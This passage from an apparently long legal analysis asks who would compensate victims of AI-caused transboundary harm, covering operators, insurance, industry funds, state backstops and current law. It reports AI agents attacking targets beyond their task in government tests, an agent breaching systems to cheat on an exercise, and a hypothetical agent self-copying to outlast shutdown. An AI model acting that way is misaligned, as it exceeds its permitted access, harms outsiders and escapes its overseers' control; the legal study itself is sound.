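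Other victims of the same attack could be in a different position. Suppose a Korean company kept its only copy of a valuable file on Hugging Face's servers in Virginia, and an agent deleted it. The company would feel the loss in Korea, but Principle 2 defines transboundary damage by where the harm to persons, property or the environment occurred. If the file is property at all, the damage was arguably in Virginia. If the agents had instead wrecked a machine in the company's office in Seoul, the damage would clearly be transboundary. It seems arbitrary for the result to depend on where a company stores its files, but the Commission was thinking of things like rivers and farms, which stay in one place.

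If there were victims on both sides of the border, Principle 6(2) would let the Korean company ask for remedies as good as those available to Hugging Face.

The principles may also not cover small losses spread across many countries. Suppose an agent enters the systems of 100 organisations, each in a different country, and each organisation spends €20,000 checking what the agent did. The total is €2 million, the same as the value of the fish killed by the tannery in the earlier example, but no country has lost more than €20,000. The Commission did not say whether such losses should be added together. If each country's loss has to be significant by itself, an operator could cause substantial damage around the world without owing anything under the principles.

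### What if a government runs the model?

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, including those made by foreign companies. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) describes tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The attacks were simulated, so nobody suffered damage and the principles did not apply.

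If an attack like this escaped from the simulation and damaged a factory in Norway, the British government could well be the operator. A body that chooses the task, starts the run and can stop it is in control of the activity, even if a foreign company made the model. If the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, OpenAI could also end the run, so a court might treat both as operators.

The United Kingdom would then be both operator and State of origin. It would have to warn Norway and pay first, ahead of any industry fund. In 2006 it opposed even residual State liability for damage caused by private companies, but here it would be liable because it ran the activity itself. The principles would apply even though the test was meant to make AI safer, because their application depends on an activity's risk, not its motive.

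The Norwegian factory owner should be able to sue in Britain under Principle 6(1). A claim in Norway could fail because of state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally do not try another country's government. The principles do not remove this obstacle, and even the 1974 Nordic convention on equal access has no express waiver of immunity.

### Warnings between governments and from companies

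On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). As under Principle 5, one government warns another, and the channel involves two countries where companies build frontier AI. But Principle 5 covers every affected state, and a channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia.

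Australia had a way to communicate, and the Australian Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team within a day of learning about the breach. The delay came earlier, when OpenAI knew about the breach and chose to wait. A channel between governments cannot prevent such a delay unless companies have to tell their governments what has happened.

Few laws yet require this for an incident like the Medicare breach. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies still decide for themselves whether to disclose. California, where OpenAI is based, passed a law in 2025 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. But the law defines those incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, so the breach probably would not have counted.

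Australia now plans to make companies report to it directly. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour (actions that a model's developers did not intend). The recommendations themselves create no duty and set no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

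A direct duty would suit AI incidents better than Principle 5 because the warning would not have to pass through a foreign government that may not know about the incident, and because the duty could cover misbehaviour that caused no damage. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting, and the company told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. But a country can enforce such a duty only against companies it has some hold over. Australia may be able to do this with OpenAI, which wants to do business there. A small country where the company has no office or sales might still have to rely on a warning from the State of origin.

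The plan also includes a new regulator and a possible "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The offence would depend on fault, unlike the operator's liability under Principle 4. A conviction would punish the company but would not in itself compensate anyone its agent had harmed.

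## Who would pay for a large AI disaster under the principles?

If an AI system caused $300 billion of physical damage abroad, victims would probably recover less than half of their losses from the operator, its insurer and an industry fund. Recovering the rest would depend on whether a government was willing to pay, and the principles do not specify how much it should contribute.

Suppose an American developer runs a frontier model on servers it rents from an American cloud company. An American software firm uses the model to build an agent that manages industrial equipment, and a manufacturer in Ohio uses the agent to update the machines in its plants. During the updates, the agent breaks into other companies' control systems and sends commands that burn out power transformers and wreck factory machinery in six other countries. Assume that the United States is the only State of origin and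 that the principles apply, which requires the wide reading of "physical consequences".

### Who is the operator?

The operator is whoever was in command or control of the activity when the incident occurred. The International Law Commission explained that this could include a person with decisive power over its technical functioning, and quoted a scholar who wrote of "actual, legal or economic control of the polluting activity".

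The developer best fits the description of an operator. It trained the model, chose the safeguards and could have cut the agent off. The software firm may be an operator too, because it decided which networks the agent could reach and what it could do without a person's approval. The cloud company could have switched off the servers, but it probably did not know what the agent was doing, so its position is closer to a landlord's. The manufacturer set the task and could have stopped it, but had no way to check how the agent worked.

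The answers change if the developer has released the model's weights and somebody else runs a copy.

| Party | Developer runs the model | Somebody else runs released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Operator | Probably not, because it no longer controls the copy |
| Software firm | Probably an operator as well | Operator if it runs the copy |
| Cloud company | Probably not | Probably not |
| User | Probably not, for an ordinary request | Operator if the user runs the copy |

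If a model's weights are released, the operator in a $300 billion disaster could be a student with a rented server, who would be strictly liable but unable to pay the victims. Theft creates the same problem, because the thief controls the copied weights when the damage happens. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which compares frontier AI with other dangerous industries, finds a useful precedent in nuclear law, where an operator with inadequate security can remain liable.

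Autonomous agents also make the test harder to apply. A developer does not stop being the operator just because its agent misbehaves. But suppose the agent copies itself onto computers that nobody has rented for it, and the copies keep running after the developer shuts down its own servers. By the time the transformers burn out, there may be nobody who can direct or stop the agent. Read literally, the words "at the time of the incident" would then leave the activity without an operator. Treating whoever last had control as the operator would be more sensible, but the definition does not provide for this.

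Principle 4 offers a way around both problems by letting a state impose liability on an "other person or entity" where appropriate. A government could make the developer liable by statute, regardless of who was running the model. This would fit the Commission's reasoning that liability should fall on the party that controls the risk most effectively or is able to pay, since the developer usually has more control over the risk than the student and is better able to pay.

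Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would go further and make the developer exclusively liable, so victims could sue nobody else. He cites research finding that companies using a model can do less to prevent harm as the model becomes more autonomous and as the developer comes to know more about it than they do. Exclusive liability would also reduce litigation. Insurers would no longer have to cover several companies for the same accident, so they could commit more money to the developer's policy.

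Tran considers it close to infeasible for lawmakers to identify the right party to hold liable in such a fragmented industry. The choice was controversial even in nuclear power. When governments drafted the Paris Convention, Germany and Austria contested the plan to place all liability on the reactor operator. One objection was that the liability could exceed what an operator could bear, and another was that other negligent parties would escape it.

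In the $300 billion example, exclusive liability would also prevent victims from claiming against the cloud company, even if it were much richer than the developer. For a loss this large, it would be better to make the developer primarily liable but still allow claims against the other companies involved, at least where they were at fault. Insurers would dislike this, and there would be more lawsuits.

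### Should developers be liable without fault?

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has argued for strict liability in several works. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI with blasting rock or keeping a tiger. American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can create large risks for others even when people are careful. The comparison works better for building frontier models, which few companies do, than for using them, which is no longer uncommon.

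Developers already face some liability. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explained in Lawfare in 2024 that a company may have to pay if it was negligent in developing, storing or releasing a system that causes physical harm. Negligent storage could include letting thieves take the system's weights. But victims would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently, which is hard when methods change every few months and companies keep many of them secret.

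The victims in the example also had no part in creating the risk. The Commission thought the case for strict liability was stronger when the defendant had introduced a risk unilaterally. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds an economic reason for treating outsiders differently from customers. A company whose product harms its customers may lose their business, which gives it some reason to be careful. A factory owner in another country who never bought the product cannot put that pressure on the company.

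Strict liability should also encourage developers to take precautions, but only up to the amount they could lose. Suppose the chance of the $300 billion disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as for the dam collapse in the earlier example. The average loss is then $30 million a year, and a precaution that removed the risk for $10 million a year would be worth buying. But a developer that owns only $60 billion can lose no more than that, so its own average loss is $6 million a year. If it cared only about money, it would not buy the precaution. Lawyers call a company that cannot pay the judgment against it "judgment-proof".

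The Commission itself noted that people generally assume strict liability leads to better management of risk, but that this "may not always hold up".

Critics worry most that liability will discourage innovation. Customers and third parties may gain far more from AI than its developer earns, so a developer that has to pay for all the harm may abandon useful work. In 2024, Trout gave this as a reason to keep insurance affordable, though he also reported that scholars are uncertain how much liability would discourage innovation. The argument supports a cap on liability or a public contribution more than a fault requirement, because fault is a poor measure of how useful a product is.

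Misuse is a stronger objection. A general-purpose model has many lawful uses, and it seems harsh to make its developer pay for every crime somebody commits with it. Principle 4 lets states keep the usual exception for a third party's intentional wrongdoing if the operator took all appropriate measures. A developer that controls access to its model can screen customers, but it gives up that control if it releases the weights. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a developer that does this is not responsible for what strangers do, or whether releasing the weights was itself the dangerous decision.

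Scholars also disagree about how much liability can achieve. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, describes van der Merwe and his co-authors as treating tort law, the law of civil wrongs, mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate AI properly. Weil replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that training and deploying these systems puts other people at risk. He admits in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that his remedies are much more controversial than his account of existing law. He says most objectors doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that his proposals are politically possible.

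The principles do not require anyone to settle this dispute, since the Commission expected states both to supervise hazardous activities and to provide for compensation. The case for strict liability is good when the developer runs the model itself, because the developer is easy to identify, holds most of the evidence and can buy insurance. The case is less clear when the weights have been released, because the developer cannot stop the copies or know who is using them.

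### What do insurers cover now?

Most current policies would be of little help in the example. By the end of 2025, few of them expressly covered harm specific to AI, according to Trout. (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the market, though it did not fund his article.) Three common types of policy might respond in some cases:

- General liability insurance might pay if an AI agent in a physical product injured someone or damaged property.
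- Errors and omissions insurance might pay a customer's claim if a negligently built agent gave wrong information or wrote faulty code.
- Cyber insurance might occasionally pay if an agent created a security weakness or made a data breach worse.

Insurance brokers expected these policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots and breaches of copyright. When the wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder. But insurers were starting to exclude AI losses explicitly. Trout cites a notice that Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, would introduce exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Other insurers, at Lloyd's of London, had begun to offer cover for financial losses from AI, including those caused by chatbots' errors, Tran reports.

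Existing insurance policies may not cover a large disaster. Trout writes that they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. The burnt-out transformers would probably fall under the last exclusion, and the insurer might also try to apply it to the factories that lost power.

Limits on each claim reduce the cover further. In Trout's example, a company with a $5 million limit per claim suffers one data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits. The insurer owes at most $5 million in total because all the lawsuits arise from the same event. The agent's attack might also count as one event, even though it did damage in six countries.

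Banning these exclusions would not make the insurance market much larger. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover by combining policies, which is less than 7 per cent of the $300 billion loss in the example. American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of around $1.1 trillion, meaning assets beyond what they expected to owe. A $300 billion claim would take more than a quarter of that surplus, which also backs the policies on every insured house, car and factory in the country.

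### Proposals for compulsory insurance

Principle 4 recommends compulsory financial security, and in a 2024 paper Trout proposed a version for AI, based on American nuclear law. Developers would have to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The law could define these events by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat or what was affected, such as critical infrastructure. Because near misses would count, insurers could learn from events that did little harm.

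Trout also supports compulsory insurance for its effect on companies, separately from its role in paying victims. The companies that move fastest may be those that most underestimate the danger, so competition may reward misjudgement. An insurance premium turns a distant and uncertain cost into a yearly bill. If cover is compulsory, reckless companies cannot avoid that bill, and careful ones do not have to compete with uninsured rivals.

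He also expects insurers to act partly as regulators. They would have too few past accidents to calculate premiums from statistics, so they would have to study how an AI system could fail and inspect the companies they insure. Nuclear insurers already send engineers to inspect reactors. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, also requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which carries out inspections. In one case, the institute told a utility's board and the national regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

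Other scholars are less optimistic. Trout acknowledges cases in which insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to work together, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. In response, he argued in 2025 that the design of the insurance requirement matters. A broad requirement with low limits would mostly cover everyday accidents, for which companies already buy insurance. He prefers one that covers only catastrophic risks, with high limits, through a single specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together. He would also bar developers from meeting the requirement solely through insurers they own individually, since self-insurance of this kind gets little outside scrutiny.

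Trout's later work also weakens part of the argument for compulsory insurance. He had expected the industry's main problem to be that companies could not pay large judgments, but after looking at their finances in mid-2025, he concluded that competition and overconfidence mattered more. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is a fair point about incentives, but he tested the companies against a $20 billion liability because insurers could cover about that much. A company that could survive a $20 billion judgment may still be insolvent after one for $300 billion.

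The size of the cap raises a similar problem. In 2024 Trout wanted a cap well above what developers could pay from their own assets, and suggested that raising it far above $200 billion would make developers reduce their activities but not take more care. He now thinks they could insure at most $20 billion commercially, so a $200 billion cap would need other funding. He envisages governments providing reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or paying some claims themselves.

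Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. This fits the principles well because they tie the hazard to the particular activity, not to the whole industry. Somebody would have to measure those abilities before the company could know what insurance to buy.

### Could AI companies pay into a common fund?

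An industry fund makes most sense for losses that no single company or insurer can cover. Tran considers pooled funds a promising part of a future scheme for AI, alongside strict liability, a single liable party and risk-sharing between countries. Tran deliberately does not design the fund, so who would contribute, and how much, remains open. Trout also cites a 2025 proposal by Benjamin Gil Friedman for "shared residual liability" among frontier AI firms. Judging by its title, the proposal would spread what one firm cannot pay across the others.

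Developers need not be the only contributors, since the Commission's model also allows contributions from those who benefit directly. For AI, that could include cloud companies and large business customers. A fee on their use of frontier models would resemble the contributions that oil importers make to the oil pollution funds.

Collecting the money in advance would be slow. If ten developers each paid $1 billion a year, they would need 30 years to save $300 billion, ignoring interest. In the American nuclear scheme, reactor operators contribute mostly after an accident, which avoids setting aside money that may never be needed. But that whole pool, including the site's insurance and the surcharge, would cover only about 5 per cent of the loss in the example.

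Relying on contributions after an accident may be riskier for AI than for nuclear power, because the accident could leave the contributors short of money. A utility can usually keep selling electricity after another company's reactor fails. Trout warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, could devastate the whole AI industry. Customers might leave, governments might order models offline, and investors might refuse to lend. The other developers would then owe the fund billions when they were least able to pay. A smaller fund collected in advance may therefore protect victims better than a larger one that depends on promised contributions.

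One advantage of a fund for victims is that they could all claim in one place. If six countries' courts handled the claims separately, the first claimants might empty the developer's accounts. Tran describes the vaccine injury schemes that Covax, the World Health Organization and UNICEF ran during the COVID-19 pandemic. They paid without requiring proof of fault, and covered people in conflict zones and in countries with weak courts. An AI fund could copy their procedure, but copying their financing would be harder, because governments and charities had a public health reason to support vaccines, whereas AI development is mostly commercial.

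A fund covering several countries would also raise arguments about fairness. Nuclear negotiators disagreed about whether a country with few or no reactors should help pay for an accident in a country with many, and Tran expects the same dispute over AI. High compulsory contributions could also keep poorer countries out, even though their people may be among the victims. Those countries could reasonably be allowed to join without contributing, because they would create little of the risk.

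### How large would the gap be?

Who would pay depends mainly on how much money the developer has. Suppose it has $60 billion that victims could reach, $20 billion of insurance, and no cap on its liability. Suppose also that ten other developers must each pay up to $4 billion into an industry fund after an accident. The fund is a generous assumption, because nobody has created one.

The victims would receive $120 billion, leaving a gap of $180 billion. If everyone's payment fell in the same proportion, a factory owner with $10 million of ruined machinery would get $4 million. The table shows the results of changing one or two assumptions at a time, in billions of dollars.

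| Situation | Insurer | Operator's own money | Industry fund | Total paid | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with $60 billion | 20 | 60 | 40 | 120 | 180 |
| Same developer, but the insurer relies on an exclusion | 0 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 200 |
| Insolvent developer | 20 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 240 |
| Developer with $250 billion | 20 | 250 | 30 | 300 | 0 |
| Developer with $250 billion, liability capped at $200 billion | 20 | 180 | 40 | 240 | 60 |
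| Student running released weights, with no insurance or fund cover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The largest technology companies might be able to pay the whole loss. Trout put the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon at hundreds of billions of dollars each in 2025. Capping such a company's liability would harm victims. In the table, the cap saves the developer $70 billion. Victims bear $60 billion of that, and the other developers pay the remaining $10 billion, subsidising a richer competitor.

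Specialist AI companies are harder to judge because their market value can far exceed what victims could collect. In March 2025, OpenAI was still losing money, but investors valued it at $300 billion because they expected future profits. A disaster could quickly destroy that expectation, and few people would buy new shares if their money went straight to a $300 billion debt. Trout observed that much of what such companies own is algorithms, brands and the knowledge of their staff, who can leave.

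In the student's case, how much victims receive depends heavily on who is liable. If the law made the developer liable for released weights, the student's row would look like one of the rows above it. The fund could instead cover accidents involving any member's model, whoever ran it. Victims would then receive at least the fund's $40 billion, and developers would have a reason to press each other to release weights carefully.

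### Would the United States or China pay foreign victims?

In the main example, the American government would face a gap of $180 billion. It could argue that the principles are non-binding and do not require it to use its own budget. It would find it harder to claim that a payment of 40 per cent was adequate.

Past practice suggests that the United States might pay voluntarily but would be unlikely to cover the full loss. It paid the Japanese fishermen in 1954 only as a favour, and Congress has not promised a fixed sum even for a nuclear accident at home. Congress would probably be less generous to factory owners in other countries.

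China has been no more specific, but others could use its 2010 argument about the operator's nationality against it. If a Chinese company caused a disaster from a data centre in a third country, that argument would support treating China as a State of origin. China would then find it hard to tell victims to seek compensation from the country that hosted the servers, though it would not necessarily have to pay them itself.

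Tran thinks rivalry between the two countries makes matters worse. A government that fears losing the AI race has a reason to let its companies push risks onto people abroad, and mistrust would make any joint scheme hard to negotiate. But six governments could seize the developer's local assets or shut American AI companies out of their markets, so the US government might offer a lump sum to protect the rest of the industry. Such a deal would favour victims in large economies over those in small ones.

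If there were also victims in the United States, Congress would presumably help them first. Principle 8(2) bars discrimination by nationality or residence in measures that implement the principles, so a relief programme for Americans alone would be hard to reconcile with it. The government could reply that the programme was ordinary disaster relief and did not implement the principles.

Another objection to using public money is that taxpayers would bear the losses while shareholders kept the profits. Tran writes that few scholars want the state to underwrite AI compensation entirely, except where the government is deeply involved in the activity or benefits from it directly. That exception could become important, because the more a government treats its AI companies as a national asset, the weaker its argument that their accidents are a private matter.

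### Would a backstop make developers careless?

Economists use the term "charity hazard" for the tendency to take less care when one expects the government to pay. A government backstop would create this hazard if it kept the developer in business, because the owners would then have good reason to expect a rescue next time. They would have no new reason to be careless if the government paid only the victims, and only after the developer had lost everything, since the owners would be no better off than without the backstop.

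The distinction may be hard to maintain. A government that depends on a company's models for defence or public services might not let it collapse, regardless of the law. Insurers and lenders may also be less careful if they expect the state to limit the losses. It would be safest for the government to pay victims quickly and then recover as much as possible from the developer, as the Commission accepted for the costs of an emergency response.

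Trout suggests that a government could also openly act as insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium that reflects its risk. If the chance of such a disaster were 1 in 10,000 a year, covering the $180 billion gap would cost $18 million a year on average. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, but the premium would rise if the company became less careful, giving it a financial reason to be careful that free cover doesn't provide.

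### Losses that nobody can pay for

Compensation stops working if a disaster is large enough. No company, fund or government could replace the world economy's output, and if AI killed everyone there would be nobody left to claim. Experts disagree widely about whether that could happen, as Trout notes, but some prominent ones take it seriously. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of human extinction from advanced AI at 10 to 20 per cent within three decades. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If he is right, a scheme that only pays for damage after it happens leaves most of the expected harm unaddressed.

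The objection shows that the principles could not compensate for such a loss. It is a weaker argument against using liability as an incentive, because the law can make a company pay for creating a risk before the worst outcome occurs.

Under Weil's proposal, when an AI system causes an accident whose harm a court can compensate, the court would add punitive damages for the much larger disaster the developer had risked. AXRP's *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, describes these accidents as "nearly catastrophic".

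Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster that nobody could pay for. The average loss is $10 million. The release also creates a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident that does $50 million of damage. To make the developer take the larger risk into account, a court would have to charge it $1 billion on top of the $50 million if the smaller accident happened, because a 1 in 100 chance of paying $1 billion also costs $10 million on average.

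This works only if the two accidents have related causes. A developer might prevent the small accident, and so escape the damages, without making the large one any less likely. Weil acknowledges this problem in an online discussion, and would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the small accident would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. A court would therefore have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened and how much a missing safeguard would have changed that probability, and experts would disagree greatly about both.

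The damages Weil proposes also conflict with the Commission's guidance against punishing the operator or letting victims profit. In the example, victims with $50 million of damage would receive $1.05 billion. Paying the extra $1 billion into a compensation fund would keep victims from profiting. It would not fully answer the objection about punishment, though the damages are meant to charge the developer for a risk, not to condemn it. Since the principles are recommendations, a state could still adopt such a rule.

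Trout's premiums avoid this conflict and do not depend on an accident happening first. The government would charge developers every year for the risk of disasters that private insurers cannot cover. For human extinction, as he says, the charge would really be a Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity is expected to cause others, rather than insurance. The government could spend the money on safety research or on preparing for emergencies.

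Setting the premium still requires an estimate of the disaster's probability. For the $10 trillion disaster, a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year implies a charge of $10 million a year, which would hardly affect a large developer. A 1 in 1,000 chance implies $10 billion a year, which might close it down. Insurers face the same uncertainty, but they can decline a risk or limit how much they will pay, and their own money is at stake. An official who sets the premium too low loses nothing personally, and the companies would lobby hard for a low figure.

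The principles do not recommend a charge for uninsurable risk. Principle 4(3) comes closest, since an operator that must buy insurance pays in advance for the part of the danger it creates that the policy covers. Beyond that, the Commission relied on prevention. Under the prevention articles, a state must authorise a hazardous activity before it begins, and can refuse. A government that seriously believed the higher of these two estimates would have to consider refusing, because no premium it collected could compensate anyone after human extinction.

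## How close does current law on AI come to what the principles ask?

No major jurisdiction has enacted the scheme in Principle 4 for frontier AI. The European Union comes closest on liability without fault, but its new rules cover only claims by individuals over defective products. Elsewhere, victims would mostly have to prove carelessness or persuade a court to extend an older rule. None of the laws discussed below requires frontier developers to carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund, or commits a government to covering what developers cannot pay.

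The table applies five tests drawn from the principles to current law in the United States and China, which have most of the frontier developers; the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters; and the European Union, one of the largest markets. It leaves out bills and proposals.

| Test | European Union | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | Partly, for defective products | Unsettled, left to state courts | Rarely | Possible, but doubtful for AI services |
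| Compulsory financial security | No | No | No | None in the Civil Code |
| Industry fund | Optional for member states | No | No | None in the Civil Code |
| State backstop | Optional, but discouraged | No | No | None in the Civil Code |
| Equal access for foreign victims | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly, subject to reciprocity |

### The European Union's rules on defective products

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) is due to apply from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even if customers only use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026). Claimants have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage, but not that anyone was careless.

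European law still requires an injured person to prove a defect, which Principle 4 does not. Someone injured by an AI system must show both that it caused the injury and that it was less safe than people were entitled to expect, which is hard when the developer holds the records. The directive eases this by letting courts order the developer to disclose evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise.

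Under the directive, a company cannot reduce its liability because a hacker exploited a weakness in its product. This is stricter than the treaties behind Principle 4, which usually make an exception for a third party's intentional wrongdoing. But the directive keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Frontier developers would have good reason to use this defence, because some dangerous abilities are discovered only after release. Member states may exclude it for particular kinds of product.

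The directive covers death, personal injury and damage to private property. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) adds that it now also covers medically recognised psychological harm and the loss of data not used exclusively for professional purposes, and removes the old caps on liability. But companies and governments cannot claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses.

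In the $300 billion example, patients injured in a blackout could claim under the directive. The companies that owned the transformers and factory machines could not, and they would bear most of the loss.

The directive also applies only to products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was running internally. If a similar agent in California injured someone in France, it would probably not count as a product on the European market. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how recent incidents have intensified the European debate about harm during testing and before commercial deployment.

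Member states must write the directive into their own law, and by June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ten others had published drafts. In a state that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company, although courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

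National parliaments generally cannot make the product rules stricter or weaker than the directive, so a state that wanted to follow Principle 4 could not just delete the word "defective" from them. It would need a separate law that bases liability on the danger of the activity, which the directive allows.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025. Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026) notes that other claims therefore depend mainly on national law. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). The Act sets safety duties and fines, but the fines do not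 compensate victims.

Reviving the 2022 proposal would not satisfy Principle 4 either, because it would only have made fault-based claims easier to prove. A European Parliament resolution of October 2020 came much closer by proposing liability without fault and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. But it would have capped an operator's liability at €2 million for death and injury and €1 million for property damage, which would be far too low for a large accident.

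### The United States: state courts and federal bills

American liability law is mostly state law, and most claims require proof of negligence. Weil compares an AI agent with an employee in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, the company would have been liable for the employee's wrong, however carefully it had trained him. Because an agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, Hugging Face would have to show that carelessness by people at OpenAI caused its losses.

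State courts could reach strict liability without new legislation by treating AI as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The decision did not establish that the company was liable, and the case involved a chatbot talking to a customer, which is very different from an AI agent attacking the power grid of someone with no connection to the company.

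Courts could also treat advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, like blasting. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that it creates a risk to digital infrastructure that care cannot remove. Treating it this way would match Principle 4 better than product liability does, since victims would not have to prove a defect. But courts have largely yet to confront the problem, according to The Indian Express's *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?*, so a foreign victim cannot rely on this treatment.

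Several members of Congress have proposed liability rules:

- The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*.
- Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would also allow negligence and strict liability claims. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) reports that it covers financial and reputational harm, which is wider than the five heads of damage in Principle 2.
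- The AI Agent Accountability Act would make developers liable for hacking if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or had reason to know, what their agents could do, as MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains. This is a fault standard.
- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

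The AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft come closest to Principle 4, but both deal only with who can sue and for what. A victim who wins against an insolvent developer would also need the principle's other measures, which are compulsory insurance or similar financial security, industry funds, and state money if those fall short.

Companies can also use contracts to shift the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large AI provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. An injured person who didn't sign the contract keeps any claim against the provider. But if that person sues the customer instead, the customer may be unable to recover the money from the provider, and the loss could fall on a small business that had little influence over how the model worked. The AI LEAD Act would bar enforcement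 of terms that unreasonably restrict a developer's liability.

### State safety laws and the White House accord

The 2026 state laws regulate developers but do not set up compensation. California's SB 813 concerns organisations that independently verify AI models, and AB 1405 concerns AI auditors. Audits may help prevent accidents, but they do not provide compensation for people who are harmed. An early version of SB 813 would have helped certified developers defend themselves against injury claims, which could have left victims worse off.

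Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act, both frontier safety laws, are also purely regulatory. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It requires large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. The state can collect penalties from a developer that breaks these rules, but the Act does not give victims a new right to sue.

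These laws may still help victims indirectly. A developer's published safety plan and incident reports are useful evidence in a negligence case, especially for claimants abroad who could not otherwise find out what precautions the developer had promised.

Congress may replace some of these laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would move the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. It would require safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews. By December 2026, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Neither description of the bill mentions payments to victims.

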